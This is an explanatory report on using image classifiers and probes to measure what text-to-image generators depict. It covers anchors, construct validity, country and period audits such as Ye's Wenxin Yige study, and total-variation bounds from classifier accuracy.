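# Using an image classifier to study what an image generator represents: accuracy, confidence scores and claims about model beliefs

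## How a classifier is used to study an image generator

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Given the prompt "a street in Nairobi", it produces an imaginary street, and a different one each time it runs. Researchers want to know what such pictures have in common, such as whether one country's streets look poorer, older or tidier than another's, and what they can conclude about the generator from such a pattern. Because sorting thousands of pictures by hand is slow, many researchers use a second program, an image classifier, which assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels such as "modern" or "traditional". Ye (2023), in *Generative AI May Prefer to Present National-level Characteristics of Cities*, did this with street views of 25 countries from Wenxin Yige, a generator run by the Chinese company Baidu.

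### From prompt to picture

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-part design that current generators share. The first part, the text encoder, converts the prompt into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Developers often use an encoder already trained on internet data and leave it unchanged. The second part, the backbone, starts from random noise and alters it in many small steps until it fits the embedding. In a diffusion model, each step removes some of the noise; a flow-matching model moves the noise towards an image along a path that the network computes. The backbone works in a compressed format, so the third part, a decoder, expands the result into pixels.

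The starting noise differs from run to run, so a prompt determines only a probability distribution over pictures. A claim about how a generator draws "cities in Kenya" is about that distribution, and supporting it takes a large sample of pictures. Commercial services also add other components around the generator, such as safety filters and tools that expand the user's prompt. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, prefer "system" to "model" because it is hard to tell which component put a given feature into the picture.

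### What the classifier does

A classifier takes an image and returns a number for each label. Its makers start with images whose labels they already know and divide them into three groups. On the training images, an automatic procedure adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its labels mostly match the known ones. The makers use the validation images, which play no part in that adjustment, to compare versions of the classifier and decide when to stop training. They keep the test images out of both stages. Accuracy on the test images, the share the classifier labels correctly, estimates how well it will do only on new images of the same kind.

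The numbers that the classifier returns are confidence scores between 0 and 1. They usually come from a formula called softmax. If the classifier computes a raw score *a* for "modern" and *b* for "traditional", its confidence in "modern" is

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Raw scores of 2 for "modern" and 0 for "traditional" become confidence scores of about 0.88 and 0.12. The confidence scores always add up to 1, so a classifier with only these two labels cannot return "neither", even for a picture of a goldfish.

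A confusion matrix breaks accuracy down by label. Here is one for an invented test set of 200 images, half from each prompt:

| | Prompt: "modern city" | Prompt: "traditional city" |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as modern | 94 | 18 |
| Classified as traditional | 6 | 82 |

The classifier labeled 176 of 200 images correctly, an accuracy of 88%. Of the 24 errors, 18 were traditional cities labeled "modern" and 6 were modern cities labeled "traditional". If the same error rates hold for other images, the classifier will overcount modern cities whenever fewer than three quarters of the cities are modern.

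### The recipe

Put together, the method has five steps.

1. Write prompts that name the attribute, such as "modern cities" and "traditional cities", and generate several hundred images from each. These are the anchor images, and the word in the prompt serves as the label.
2. Train a classifier on most of the anchors.
3. Measure its accuracy on anchors held back from training.
4. Write prompts that leave the attribute out and name something else, such as a country. Run the resulting target images through the classifier.
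5. Compare groups of target images, for instance country by country.

The comparison in the last step can use either the share of images that score above 0.5 or the average score, and the two can differ widely. If a hundred images all score 0.55 for "modern", the share is 100% and the average is 0.55.

Some studies keep this logic and drop the trained classifier. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), an audit of five generators, uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common numerical space. It averages the positions of the traditional anchors and of the modern anchors, and gives each image *x* the score

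s = cos(x, μ_trad) − cos(x, μ_mod),

where cos is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree, and the two μ are the averages. A positive score means that the image lies closer to the traditional anchors.

Luccioni and colleagues grouped portraits by visual similarity instead of assigning attribute labels. They generated 2,040 portraits from 68 prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted them into 24 clusters, and then counted how many portraits of 146 professions fell into each cluster. They avoided labels because an invented person has no gender or ethnicity for a classifier to get right or wrong. An invented city likewise has no income per head. Labels for such images can be checked only against the prompt and the way the picture looks.

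### Anchors from the generator or from the world

The anchors in the recipe above come from the generator, but they can also be real photographs, and the choice changes what the labels mean.

When the anchors are the generator's own images, "modern" means "like the pictures this generator makes for the words *modern cities*". Ye chose this variant because generated pictures may not match reality, in which case real photographs would be a poor guide to how the generator treats the word. Anchors and targets also share a visual style, so the classifier does not have to handle a change from photographs to synthetic images. However, the scale applies to only one generator, so a figure of 60% modern for that generator cannot be compared with 70% for another. For example, if a generator draws "modern cities" only as glass towers, the classifier may label a new, low-rise suburb as traditional.

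Training the classifier on real photographs lets researchers measure every generator on the same scale, using labels that people assigned independently of the generators, but the classifier then has to judge images unlike those it was trained on. This approach is common. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that most measured bias by classifying the generated images, several of them with ready-made tools such as the face classifier FairFace. Of the 36 papers, 32 dealt with gender and only 6 with differences between regions or cultures.

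The method began as a way of grading generators. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) and *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) proposed training a classifier on generated images and testing it on real ones. The reasoning was that a good generator's images should be able to replace real training data. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) turned this idea into a standard metric in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. Later, bias audits of text-to-image systems used classifiers instead to identify what the generated images depict.

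Shmelkov and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training on real images and testing on generated ones, which is close to an audit with real anchors. Real images provided a check on the result in both tests. An audit with the generator's own anchors lacks that check because its training, test and target images all come from the generator.

### Output classifiers and activation probes

Researchers use "probing" for two methods that support different conclusions about a generator. An output classifier receives only the finished pictures. An activation probe is a simple model that predicts an attribute from the generator's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named linear classifiers of this kind "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network.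 An outsider can run an output classifier on pictures from any commercial service, but needs access to the network itself to use an activation probe.

Even with that access, a successful probe does not show that the model has learned the information the probe finds, or that the model uses it. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the random layers, although those layers had learned nothing. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes that a main limitation of the technique is that a probe may pick up information the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the warning.

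Information theory supports one inference from a generator's images to its activations. If X affects Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the wording of the prompt, Y the activations and Z the finished image. If the word used in the prompt can be inferred from the images, the activations must have carried at least as much information about that word as the images do. This is a weak conclusion, because any generator that responds to prompts must pass on some information about them. The information is also only about the word "modern", and the activations could carry it as a loose bundle of towers, glass and wide roads, without any single internal quantity for modernity.

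### Construct validity

If the classifier labels 95% of the held-out anchors correctly, it can recover the word in the prompt from the picture. Whether it measures economic development or tradition is a separate question, which social scientists call construct validity.

A construct is something that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. One example in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) is socioeconomic status. Income can stand in for it, but would understate the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income. The "level of development" of a pictured street is also a construct, and the confidence score stands in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after.

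Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree, and they list several kinds of evidence for it. Two of these apply directly to image classifiers. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other, well-tested measurements of the same thing, which might include ratings by people who know the cities. Discriminant validity means that the score does not vary with things it is not supposed to measure, such as the weather or the time of day. A related requirement is reliability, which means that repeating the measurement gives about the same result, for instance after retraining the classifier on new anchors.

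Checks of this kind are not routine in AI research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for the construct validity of their test.

### Four claims

Studies that use this method tend to move between four claims, each stronger than the last, without distinguishing them. For example, Ye takes a validation accuracy near 0.9 as a sign that Wenxin Yige's "understanding of economic development" shows in its pictures, moving directly from the weakest claim to the strongest. The rest of this report is about which kind of evidence supports each claim.

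The weakest claim such a study can make is that the images differ by prompt. *GeoDiv* (2026), an audit of how generators depict different countries, reports that 77% of its car images for Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved one. Supporting this claim requires a large enough sample and a reliable way of recognising road surfaces, but no theory of the generator.

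A further claim is that the target images resemble one set of anchors more than the other. In *Exposing Blindspots*, images for the United States were closer to the modern anchors in all five generators, by 0.05 to 0.10 on the cosine scale, while images for China were not significantly closer to either set in any of them. Construct validity starts to matter with this claim, because the resemblance can come from a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label among the anchors but isn't the attribute of interest. For example, if most of the "traditional" anchors show evening light, a target image can score as traditional because it shows a sunset.

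Researchers may also claim that the generator represents the attribute internally. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues distinguish three senses of "represents", from loosest to strictest: an internal state may carry information about something, carry it in a form the system could use, or actually be used. They do not treat the strictest sense as the only correct one. But in the loosest sense, any generator that responds to the word "modern" represents something about modernity, so the claim is hardly worth testing. The claim is more useful if it requires that activations carry information about the attribute and that the generator uses those activations to produce the image. Harding proposed the same two conditions for language models in 2023, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts. Scores computed from finished images cannot test the second condition,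 so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the image changes accordingly.

The strongest claim is that the generator believes or understands something about the attribute. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates concepts, such as "cat" or "election", from propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. He points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, the content could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A generator that links Nigeria with gravel roads is similarly ambiguous. The link might mean that roads in Nigeria are mostly unpaved, or that pictures with Nigeria in the caption mostly show unpaved roads. The second could be true even if the first is false, and both would lead to the same pictures.

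Donald Davidson's programme of "radical interpretation", as Chalmers presents it, tries to work out a person's beliefs from behaviour alone, so a follower of Davidson would see no need to examine the generator's internals. They would still want varied behaviour, including cases where rival interpretations predict different outputs, and an average score over pictures of streets is a very narrow sample. Chalmers also allows for descriptions that claim less than belief. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal without having beliefs in the ordinary sense, and a generator might have a "model" of cities in much the same way. This description avoids the dispute over whether a generator has a mind, but it doesn't settle whether the model is of Nigerian roads or of captioned photographs.

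## Audits of generators already in use

To audit an image generator, researchers send prompts to a finished system and measure the pictures it returns, without changing the training data or the network. Ye's study of Wenxin Yige is a small audit with a simple design, so it is easy to follow how the pictures are turned into percentages and then into a conclusion about the generator. Two larger audits, one of cultural imagery and one of historical scenes, used different anchors and stricter statistics.

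### The Wenxin Yige study

Baidu released Wenxin Yige, a platform that makes pictures from simple prompts in Chinese, in 2022. Ye, who posted the study in October 2023, asked whether the generator distinguishes richer from poorer cities in a way that matches reality, and whether its pictures of different countries lean towards traditional or modern streets. Ye used a separate scale and classifier for each question. Ye names the platform but not the network behind it. The documentation of ERNIE Bot, a software package for calling Baidu's models, lists "ernie-vilg-v2" as the Wenxin Yige model, but a commercial service can change its model at any time, so a repeat of the study might test a different one.

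For the anchors, Ye generated 500 street views from each of four prompts that named no country: "economically underdeveloped cities", "economically developed cities", "traditional cities" and "modern cities". Ye ruled out real photographs as anchors because generated pictures may not match reality. That is a good reason for studying what the generator draws for the word "modern", but it does not help answer Ye's other question, whether the pictures match reality.

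The paper says a human observer can easily see the differences between the four sets, though no human raters took part. Underdeveloped cities had disorderly streets and old, run-down buildings, while developed ones were neat. Traditional cities had low buildings, narrow cobbled streets and sometimes lanterns, and modern ones had residential or commercial towers. These features determine what the labels mean in the results, so a "modern" city is roughly a city with towers.

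Both classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, a standard design for image recognition. Each had 1,000 anchors to work with, which Ye divided 7:2:1 into 700 training, 200 validation and 100 test images. Training ran for 100 epochs, meaning 100 passes through the training images, and both classifiers ended with a validation accuracy near 0.9. On the test images they did slightly better:

| Prompt for the image | Classified as underdeveloped | Classified as developed |
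|---|---|---|
| Economically underdeveloped cities | 43 | 7 |
| Economically developed cities | 0 | 50 |

| Prompt for the image | Classified as traditional | Classified as modern |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional cities | 50 | 0 |
| Modern cities | 3 | 47 |

The classifiers were 93% correct for development and 97% for modernity. They labeled seven underdeveloped cities as developed and three modern cities as traditional, and made no errors in the opposite direction on either scale. If the same error rates hold for the country images, the classifiers overcount developed cities and undercount modern ones, so the raw country percentages need a correction.

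### Results for 25 countries

Ye then generated 100 street views for each of 25 countries, without naming a city, and ran all 2,500 through both classifiers. The results, as the paper groups them, were these:

| Countries | Classified as developed | Classified as modern |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries in North America and Oceania | over 80% | a large share |
| Developed countries in Europe | over 80% | a minority |
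| China and Japan | 75–80% | 30–40% |
| Latin America | 50–75% | a minority |
| Other Asian countries and Africa | under 50% | under 50% |

The paper puts every developed country in the sample above 80%, but Japan appears between 75% and 80%, so that statement must exclude Japan.

The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be estimated. For a country whose true share is 75%, the standard error with 100 images is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 0.043, so the measured share would fall between roughly 67% and 83% in 95 samples out of 100. The boundaries at 75% and 80% are therefore too close together for samples of this size, and the difference between Japan and a country at 82% could easily be sampling error. Chance is a very poor explanation for the gap between the countries under 50% and those over 80%, which is more than four standard errors wide.

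On the modern scale, every group except North America and Oceania is mostly "traditional", but the label probably covers quite different streets. Cobbles and old façades would put a European street close to the traditional anchors. A street of low buildings in an African country might have neither and still be labelled traditional because it has no towers.

### From a classifier's labels to "Wenxin's perspective"

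Ye moves from describing pictures to describing the generator's mind mostly through a change in vocabulary. After reading "understanding" into the validation accuracy, Ye presents the test results as the classifiers agreeing with Wenxin, treats the labels on the country images as Wenxin's "interpretation" of the countries, and describes how cities look "from Wenxin's perspective". The only evidence throughout is the labels that a ResNet-50 gave to pictures.

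Wenxin Yige generated the country images, and a separate network that Ye trained labeled them. The paper, however, describes the images as categorized "by the same AI system", which wrongly suggests that Wenxin Yige classified its own images.

On a charitable reading, the classifier summarizes how Wenxin Yige illustrates the four phrases, since it learned its labels from that generator's pictures. But the summary also depends on the classifier's own training. If retraining it from different starting weights changed the labels of a few hundred borderline streets, then in the paper's terms Wenxin's perspective on those countries would have changed, even though the generator was the same.

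The paper is more careful elsewhere. Its title says the generator "may prefer" stereotypes, and the discussion calls these stereotypes "potential". These hedges only address whether the stereotypes exist, and the paper still uses "understanding" and "perspective" without qualification.

### Is the pattern a continental stereotype?

Ye concludes that Wenxin Yige appears to summarize cities by continental region, with some national features added. Calling this a stereotype implies that the pictures are wrong in some way, either because a country's average is inaccurate or because its pictures vary too little. Supporting either claim requires something to compare the pictures with.

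The paper offers real-world counterexamples to the averages. The United States has traditional towns in New England and declining industrial cities in the Rust Belt, and 14 of the 20 countries with the most skyscrapers are developing countries, including China, India, Thailand and Mexico. These facts show that the pictures leave something out, but not what the percentages should have been. A country can have hundreds of skyscrapers and still have mostly low-rise streets, so its skyscraper count can't be used to work out what share of street views should be modern.

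Continent also correlates with income in the sample. African countries are on average much poorer than European ones, so a generator that depicted each country's income accurately, without representing continents, would produce a similar grouping. Separating the two explanations requires countries that share a region but differ in income, such as China and Japan. Their scores are similar despite Japan's much higher income per head, which suggests regional grouping. However, the other Asian countries score far below both, so the group cannot be Asia as a whole.

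To examine variety, the paper plots the distribution of confidence scores for each country. For most countries, the scores cluster in a small part of the range on both scales, which Ye contrasts with the large differences between and within real cities. This clustering suggests that the generated streets lack variety, but images of different streets could also receive similar scores.

In *Place identity*, Jang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked DALL·E 2 for pictures of 64 cities and measured their similarity to an outside reference, images from a Google search. They concluded that generators can capture the features that make a city recognisable. Search results are also a selection, and presumably favour landmarks over ordinary streets, but comparing against them can at least show that a generator has done poorly.

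### When the prompt names a place within the country

All of Ye's country prompts left the city unspecified. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025), in *AI's Blind Spots*, show how much this can matter. They made 150 street views for every US state, every state capital and the bare prompt "USA", using two open generators, FLUX 1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large. A separate vision network, DINOv2, turned each image into a list of numbers. The researchers then measured how far apart the sets of images lay, using the Fréchet distance:

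d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average position of a set of images and Σ describes how the images spread around it. The distance is small when two sets have similar averages and spreads.

Images of states with similar landscapes often clustered together. In FLUX, Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah formed one cluster, and Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed another. So FLUX produces a distinct New England when the prompt asks for it, whereas New England was one of the places missing from Wenxin Yige's images of America. The "USA" images, by contrast, were closest to those for urbanized states. Their distance from the state images in FLUX was 332 for New Jersey and 2,595 for Hawaii; in Stable Diffusion it was 414 for Illinois and 3,353 for Arizona.

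Beneduce and colleagues infer that the national prompt collapses into a metropolitan stereotype. The long distances support this less than they seem to, because even a balanced mixture of all fifty states would lie far from an unusual state like Hawaii. The closeness to a few urban states is stronger evidence, since a mixed set would have a wider spread than any one state and would not match New Jersey especially well.

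Their distinction between geographic knowledge and geographic diversity is useful for interpreting the Wenxin Yige study. A generator may have learned what many parts of a country look like and still draw only one kind of street when the prompt names only the country. Ye's country images could be narrow for that reason. Testing this with city and province prompts would have required a few thousand more pictures.

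Generators can also depict named places incorrectly. FLUX gave European-looking architecture to Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre, three small US capitals, and Stable Diffusion gave Olympia, the capital of Washington state, buildings in an ancient Greek style. The most likely explanation is the cities' names, since Frankfort is one letter away from Frankfurt and the original Olympia is in Greece. A classifier might well have labeled the Greek-looking Olympia "traditional", and an auditor who saw only the score could have wrongly concluded that the generator represents Washington state as traditional.

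### Five open generators and a traditional–modern score

*Exposing Blindspots* covers five generators that, unlike the closed Wenxin Yige, anyone can download and run with fixed settings. Its researchers ran an image-editing experiment and also generated pictures from prompts that named China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States, and from prompts that named no country. The prompts covered 36 subjects, from staple foods to landmarks, each in three versions: "Traditional house in Kenya", "Modern house in Kenya" and "House in Kenya", for example, all followed by "photorealistic".

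The score subtracts similarity to the modern anchors from similarity to the traditional ones, so a negative value means a modern lean. For each country and generator, the researchers ran a permutation test, which reshuffles labels at random within each subject category and counts how often chance produces a result as large as the real one. With seven tests per generator, a few could look significant by luck, so they also applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms. Asterisks mark the averages that remained significant:

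| Prompt names | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1 schnell | HiDream-I1-Dev | Qwen-Image | NextStep-1-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.06* | −0.05* | −0.10* | −0.05* | −0.07* |
| No country | −0.07* | −0.04* | −0.08* | −0.06* | −0.06* |
| China | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| India | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Kenya | 0.01 | 0.04* | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Korea | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
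| Nigeria | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Pictures from prompts that name no country lean modern in every generator, as do those for the United States. Of the 25 results for the other five countries, only Kenya in FLUX.1 is significant. India's average is above zero in all five generators, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a lean, but this evidence is too weak to call the pictures of India traditional.

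The last column of the study's table labels every average "traditional" or "modern" according to its sign, even when the average rounds to 0.00 and the sign comes from digits the table omits. China in HiDream is labeled "traditional" with an average of 0.00 and a p-value of 0.99, meaning that random reshuffling nearly always gives a result at least as large. Three other averages are also 0.00, but China in FLUX.1 and Nigeria in NextStep are labeled "traditional" and Kenya in NextStep is labeled "modern". Readers of this table can see the average and p-value beside each label and disregard the label. Ye's main results are forced labels of the same kind, applied to individual images.

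Subtracting one similarity from another can also hide which of the two produced the result. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the US images had a similarity of 0.79 to the modern anchors, lower than any other country's. They still scored as the most modern of the six countries because their similarity to the traditional anchors was even lower, at 0.73, while every other country's was at least 0.80. In all five generators, the US images were the least similar to the traditional anchors. If those anchors pool pictures from all six countries, most of them show Asian or African scenes, and an image could have a low similarity to them because it looks American, whatever period it shows.

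The country averages also depend on the choice of subjects. Clothing and sport scored as modern for every country, while houses, landmarks and religious rituals scored as traditional for most countries but often as modern for the United States. An audit of street views alone, like Ye's, would probably give different averages from one that includes sport and clothing, even for the same generator.

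### Visual style and historical periods

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, trained their classifier on real artworks. Their dataset, HistVis, contains 30,000 images from three open generators: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 schnell. Every prompt has the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". They combined 100 activities, such as cooking or listening to music, with ten periods (five centuries and five 20th-century decades), and made ten images per combination with each generator. Because the same activities appear in every period, a change in style between periods cannot come from a change in activity.

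The classifier, a simple layer on top of DINOv2, sorts images into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić trained it on 6,400 images from WikiArt, an online art collection, and kept 1,600 for validation, where it reached an accuracy of 0.89. They call the layer a linear probe, but it classifies the generator's output images, not the generator's activations. A separate colour measurement then splits off black-and-white photographs as a sixth style, "monochrome".

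Their Visual Style Dominance score is the share of the most common style among a generator's images for one period:

VSD(m, t) = max over s of P(s | m, t),

where m is the generator, t the period and s the style. If 880 of 1,000 images for the 17th century are paintings, the score is 0.88. With six equally common styles it would be about 0.17.

| Period | FLUX.1 schnell | SD3 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
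| 17th century | 0.88 painting | 0.86 painting | 0.93 engraving |
| 19th century | 0.58 painting | 0.64 painting | 0.61 engraving |
| 1910s | 0.75 monochrome | 0.82 monochrome | 0.73 monochrome |
| 1950s | 0.50 monochrome | 0.54 monochrome | 0.66 monochrome |
| 1990s | 0.95 photograph | 0.96 photograph | 0.50 illustration |
| 21st century | 0.84 photograph | 0.94 photograph | 0.83 illustration |

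No prompt asked for a style, so these styles are defaults. They roughly match the media people used to make pictures in each period. The outside scale can also be used to compare generators. SDXL's images of the 17th century look like engravings, while those from the other two generators look like paintings.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tried to include the classifier's errors in their margins of error. They drew 5,000 random resamples of each set of images. In each resample, they kept or changed every label with a probability based on the classifier's precision for that style, which is the share of those labels that are correct. If about 80% of its "drawing" labels are correct, they kept a "drawing" label 80% of the time. For FLUX.1 in the 1950s, the resulting ranges for monochrome and colour photographs overlap, so neither style is reliably dominant. SDXL's images for the 20th century are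 so mixed that the leading style is illustration in the main table but monochrome in the appendix.

This procedure does more about classifier error than Ye or *Exposing Blindspots* did, but it doesn't correct the error. The labels already contain the classifier's mistakes, and the procedure adds simulated ones, which tends to lower a dominant share. SDXL's score for the 1990s, for example, falls from 0.50 to 0.44. The precision figures also come from WikiArt, and the classifier may do better or worse on generated pictures.

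In a follow-up test of SDXL, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić changed the prompts to ask for "a photorealistic image" and told the generator to avoid black and white. The classifier still labelled most of the 17th-century images as engravings (0.83). The share labelled as illustrations rose from 0.35 to 0.82 for the 20th century and from 0.83 to 0.90 for the 21st. SDXL may have responded to the request for photorealism with more illustrations, or it may have produced glossy, photograph-like pictures that the classifier, trained on WikiArt, mistook for illustrations. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić take the first view and conclude that prompting alone does not easily remove the generator's defaults. The scores fit either explanation, and someone would have to look at the pictures to choose between them.

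The study also checked for anachronisms. A language model listed objects that might wrongly appear in the images, and three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, voted on whether each one did. At least one anachronism appeared in 25% of SD3's images for the 1930s, while SDXL's rate stayed below 7% in every period. Some of the anachronisms were related to the activity shown, such as headphones on an 18th-century person listening to music.

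### From a pattern to its cause

All three studies establish patterns in what generators produce, with good evidence for the largest differences. They also use language about the generator's internal workings. *Exposing Blindspots* aims to "expose model-internal cultural priors", and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suggest from the anachronisms that periods are "not cleanly separated in the latent spaces", the numerical spaces in which a generator works. The headphones do not show that, because a generator could keep the 18th and 21st centuries distinct internally and still draw headphones if the words "listening to music" influenced the picture more than the date did. Better statistics would not settle the matter, because a significance test can rule out chance as the source of a pattern but cannot show which of the other possible sources produced it.

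Wenxin Yige's low scores for African countries could have several causes. The training photographs captioned with those countries may have shown mostly poor streets. The network may instead have learned from varied photographs but generated the most common kind too often. Or the platform may have added words such as "dusty" or "crowded" to the prompt before the generator received it. Any of these would lower the share of "developed" images, so Ye's percentages do not show which explanation is correct.

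*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compares images made from original and rewritten prompts, and finds 13 to 15 descriptive terms per generator that are significantly more common after rewriting. The researchers could separate the effect of rewriting from that of the generator only because they could turn rewriting off. Running open models directly, as in *Exposing Blindspots* and HistVis, avoids hidden rewriting by a platform. Patterns in the images could still come from the training data, the text encoder or the image network, and researchers cannot tell from the outputs alone how much each contributes.

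### Do country images fall into regional stereotypes?

The findings of Ye and *Exposing Blindspots* agree most clearly on the United States, whose images look more modern than those of most other countries in both studies. Images of developed countries in Oceania looked similarly modern in Ye's sample, but *Exposing Blindspots* did not test any of those countries. HistVis provides no evidence on differences between countries because its prompts name only periods.

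*Exposing Blindspots* also reports a separate result that supports regional grouping. The study sorted each generator's images into visual clusters and compared how each country's images were spread over them. On a scale where 1 means identical, China and Korea scored 0.888 and Kenya and Nigeria 0.864. The highest score, 0.892, was between the United States and prompts that named no country. India often came closest to the United States or to the prompts without a country, which does not fit a continental pattern. Real streets in Kenya and Nigeria also have things in common, and the study has no matching figure for photographs, so it is hard to know how much similarity is too much.

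*GeoDiv* used a vision-language model to rate the affluence shown in 160,000 images from four generators on a scale from 1 to 5. India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average of 2.31, and Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, with an average of 3.53. Both groups include Asian countries and countries from other continents. The ratings therefore fit the idea that generators link a country's name to its wealth, or its reputation for wealth, better than the idea that they use a single picture for each continent. The pattern was weaker in FLUX.1, which made nearly everything look polished, so its strength varies between generators.

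The studies agree more about lack of variety. In *GeoDiv*, none of the four generators showed a wide range of living standards within a country. Images of India and Japan varied least on the wealth and upkeep ratings, so the problem was not confined to poor countries. On the same test, real photographs from GeoDE, a worldwide collection, varied only slightly more in wealth than the generated images. They varied much more in upkeep, scoring 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, against an average of 0.34 for the generators. These results give some support to Ye's complaint about narrow ranges, though more for upkeep than for wealth.

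Whether a narrow, typical picture is also a stereotype depends on what people believe about the group, which none of these measurements includes. *ViSAGe* (2024) comes closer by comparing a generator's default images of 135 identity groups with images showing attributes stereotypically linked to each group, and with images showing attributes that are not. For 121 of the groups, the default images were more similar to the stereotyped set. A count that high would be extremely unlikely if each group were equally likely to fall on either side. But like the "traditional" labels in *Exposing Blindspots*, the count records only the direction of a difference, not its size, so a group whose two similarities barely differ adds as much to the 121 as one whose images are all caricature.

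## What classification accuracy measures

When a classifier is trained on two equally large sets of images, a validation accuracy like Ye's sets a lower limit on how far apart the two sets are as probability distributions. Showing that this distance has anything to do with understanding requires a separate argument.

### Accuracy and overlap

Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of pictures from the prompts "modern cities" and "traditional cities". Let p(x) be the probability that the first prompt produces the picture x, and q(x) the probability that the second one does. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

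TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible pictures. TV is 0 if both prompts produce the same pictures equally often, and 1 if no picture can come from both. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, describe it as the fraction of one distribution that would have to change to make it identical to the other.

The best possible classifier assigns every picture to the prompt more likely to have produced it. Its accuracy is ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so the sum comes to 1 + TV, and

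best accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

Take an invented generator that draws only three kinds of street:

| Kind of street | Prompt: "modern cities" | Prompt: "traditional cities" |
|---|---|---|
| Towers | 70% | 10% |
| Mixed | 20% | 20% |
| Low and cobbled | 10% | 70% |

Here TV is ½ (0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6. The best rule labels towers "modern" and cobbled streets "traditional", and guesses on the mixed images. It is right 80% of the time, which matches the formula.

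A real classifier, trained on a limited number of images, can at most equal the best one. If its true accuracy is *a*, meaning its accuracy over everything the two prompts could produce, then

TV ≥ 2a − 1.

Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) derive this inequality in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* and use it to judge how closely synthetic data match real data. They also show that the true distance exceeds this lower bound by twice the difference between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible error rate.

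### The limits for Wenxin Yige

Ye's development classifier labelled 93 of 100 test images correctly and the modernity classifier 97, which gives limits of 0.86 and 0.94. Because 100 images are a small sample, the true accuracies could be somewhat higher or lower. Wilson's interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives these ranges:

| Classifier | Test accuracy | 95% interval for true accuracy | Limit on TV (2a − 1) | 95% interval for that limit |
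|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed or underdeveloped | 0.93 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.86 | 0.73–0.93 |
| Modern or traditional | 0.97 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83–0.98 |

The total variation distance could be higher than the upper ends of the ranges in the last column, and could be 1 on both scales, if the classifiers missed some of the differences. The lower ends matter more, and even there, almost three quarters of the pictures of underdeveloped cities would have to change for the two prompts to produce the same distribution. The ranges for the two scales overlap, so the data do not show that Wenxin Yige separates modern from traditional more sharply than rich from poor.

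Michel and Näf's own formula for a 95% lower confidence limit gives 0.78 for development and 0.88 for modernity. These are higher partly because the formula allows for error in one direction only and assumes that a label with no mistakes in 50 images has no sampling error. That assumption is unsafe for a test set this small, because a classifier that is right 94% of the time will still get all 50 right about once in 22 tries.

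People may not notice the difference between two sets of images even when the total variation (TV) distance between them is large. If every "modern" picture had a white pixel in one corner and no "traditional" picture did, TV would be 1 even if the pictures were otherwise alike.

### Classifier two-sample tests

Statisticians use the same procedure to test whether two samples come from different distributions. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) train a classifier to tell which sample each item came from and measure its accuracy on held-out items. They then calculate how often an accuracy that high would occur if the two distributions were the same.

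If the two sets of images came from the same distribution, the number of labels the classifier got right would behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 100 test images, accuracy would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A score of 59 out of 100 is enough to reject chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 93 is more than eight standard deviations above the 50 expected by chance.

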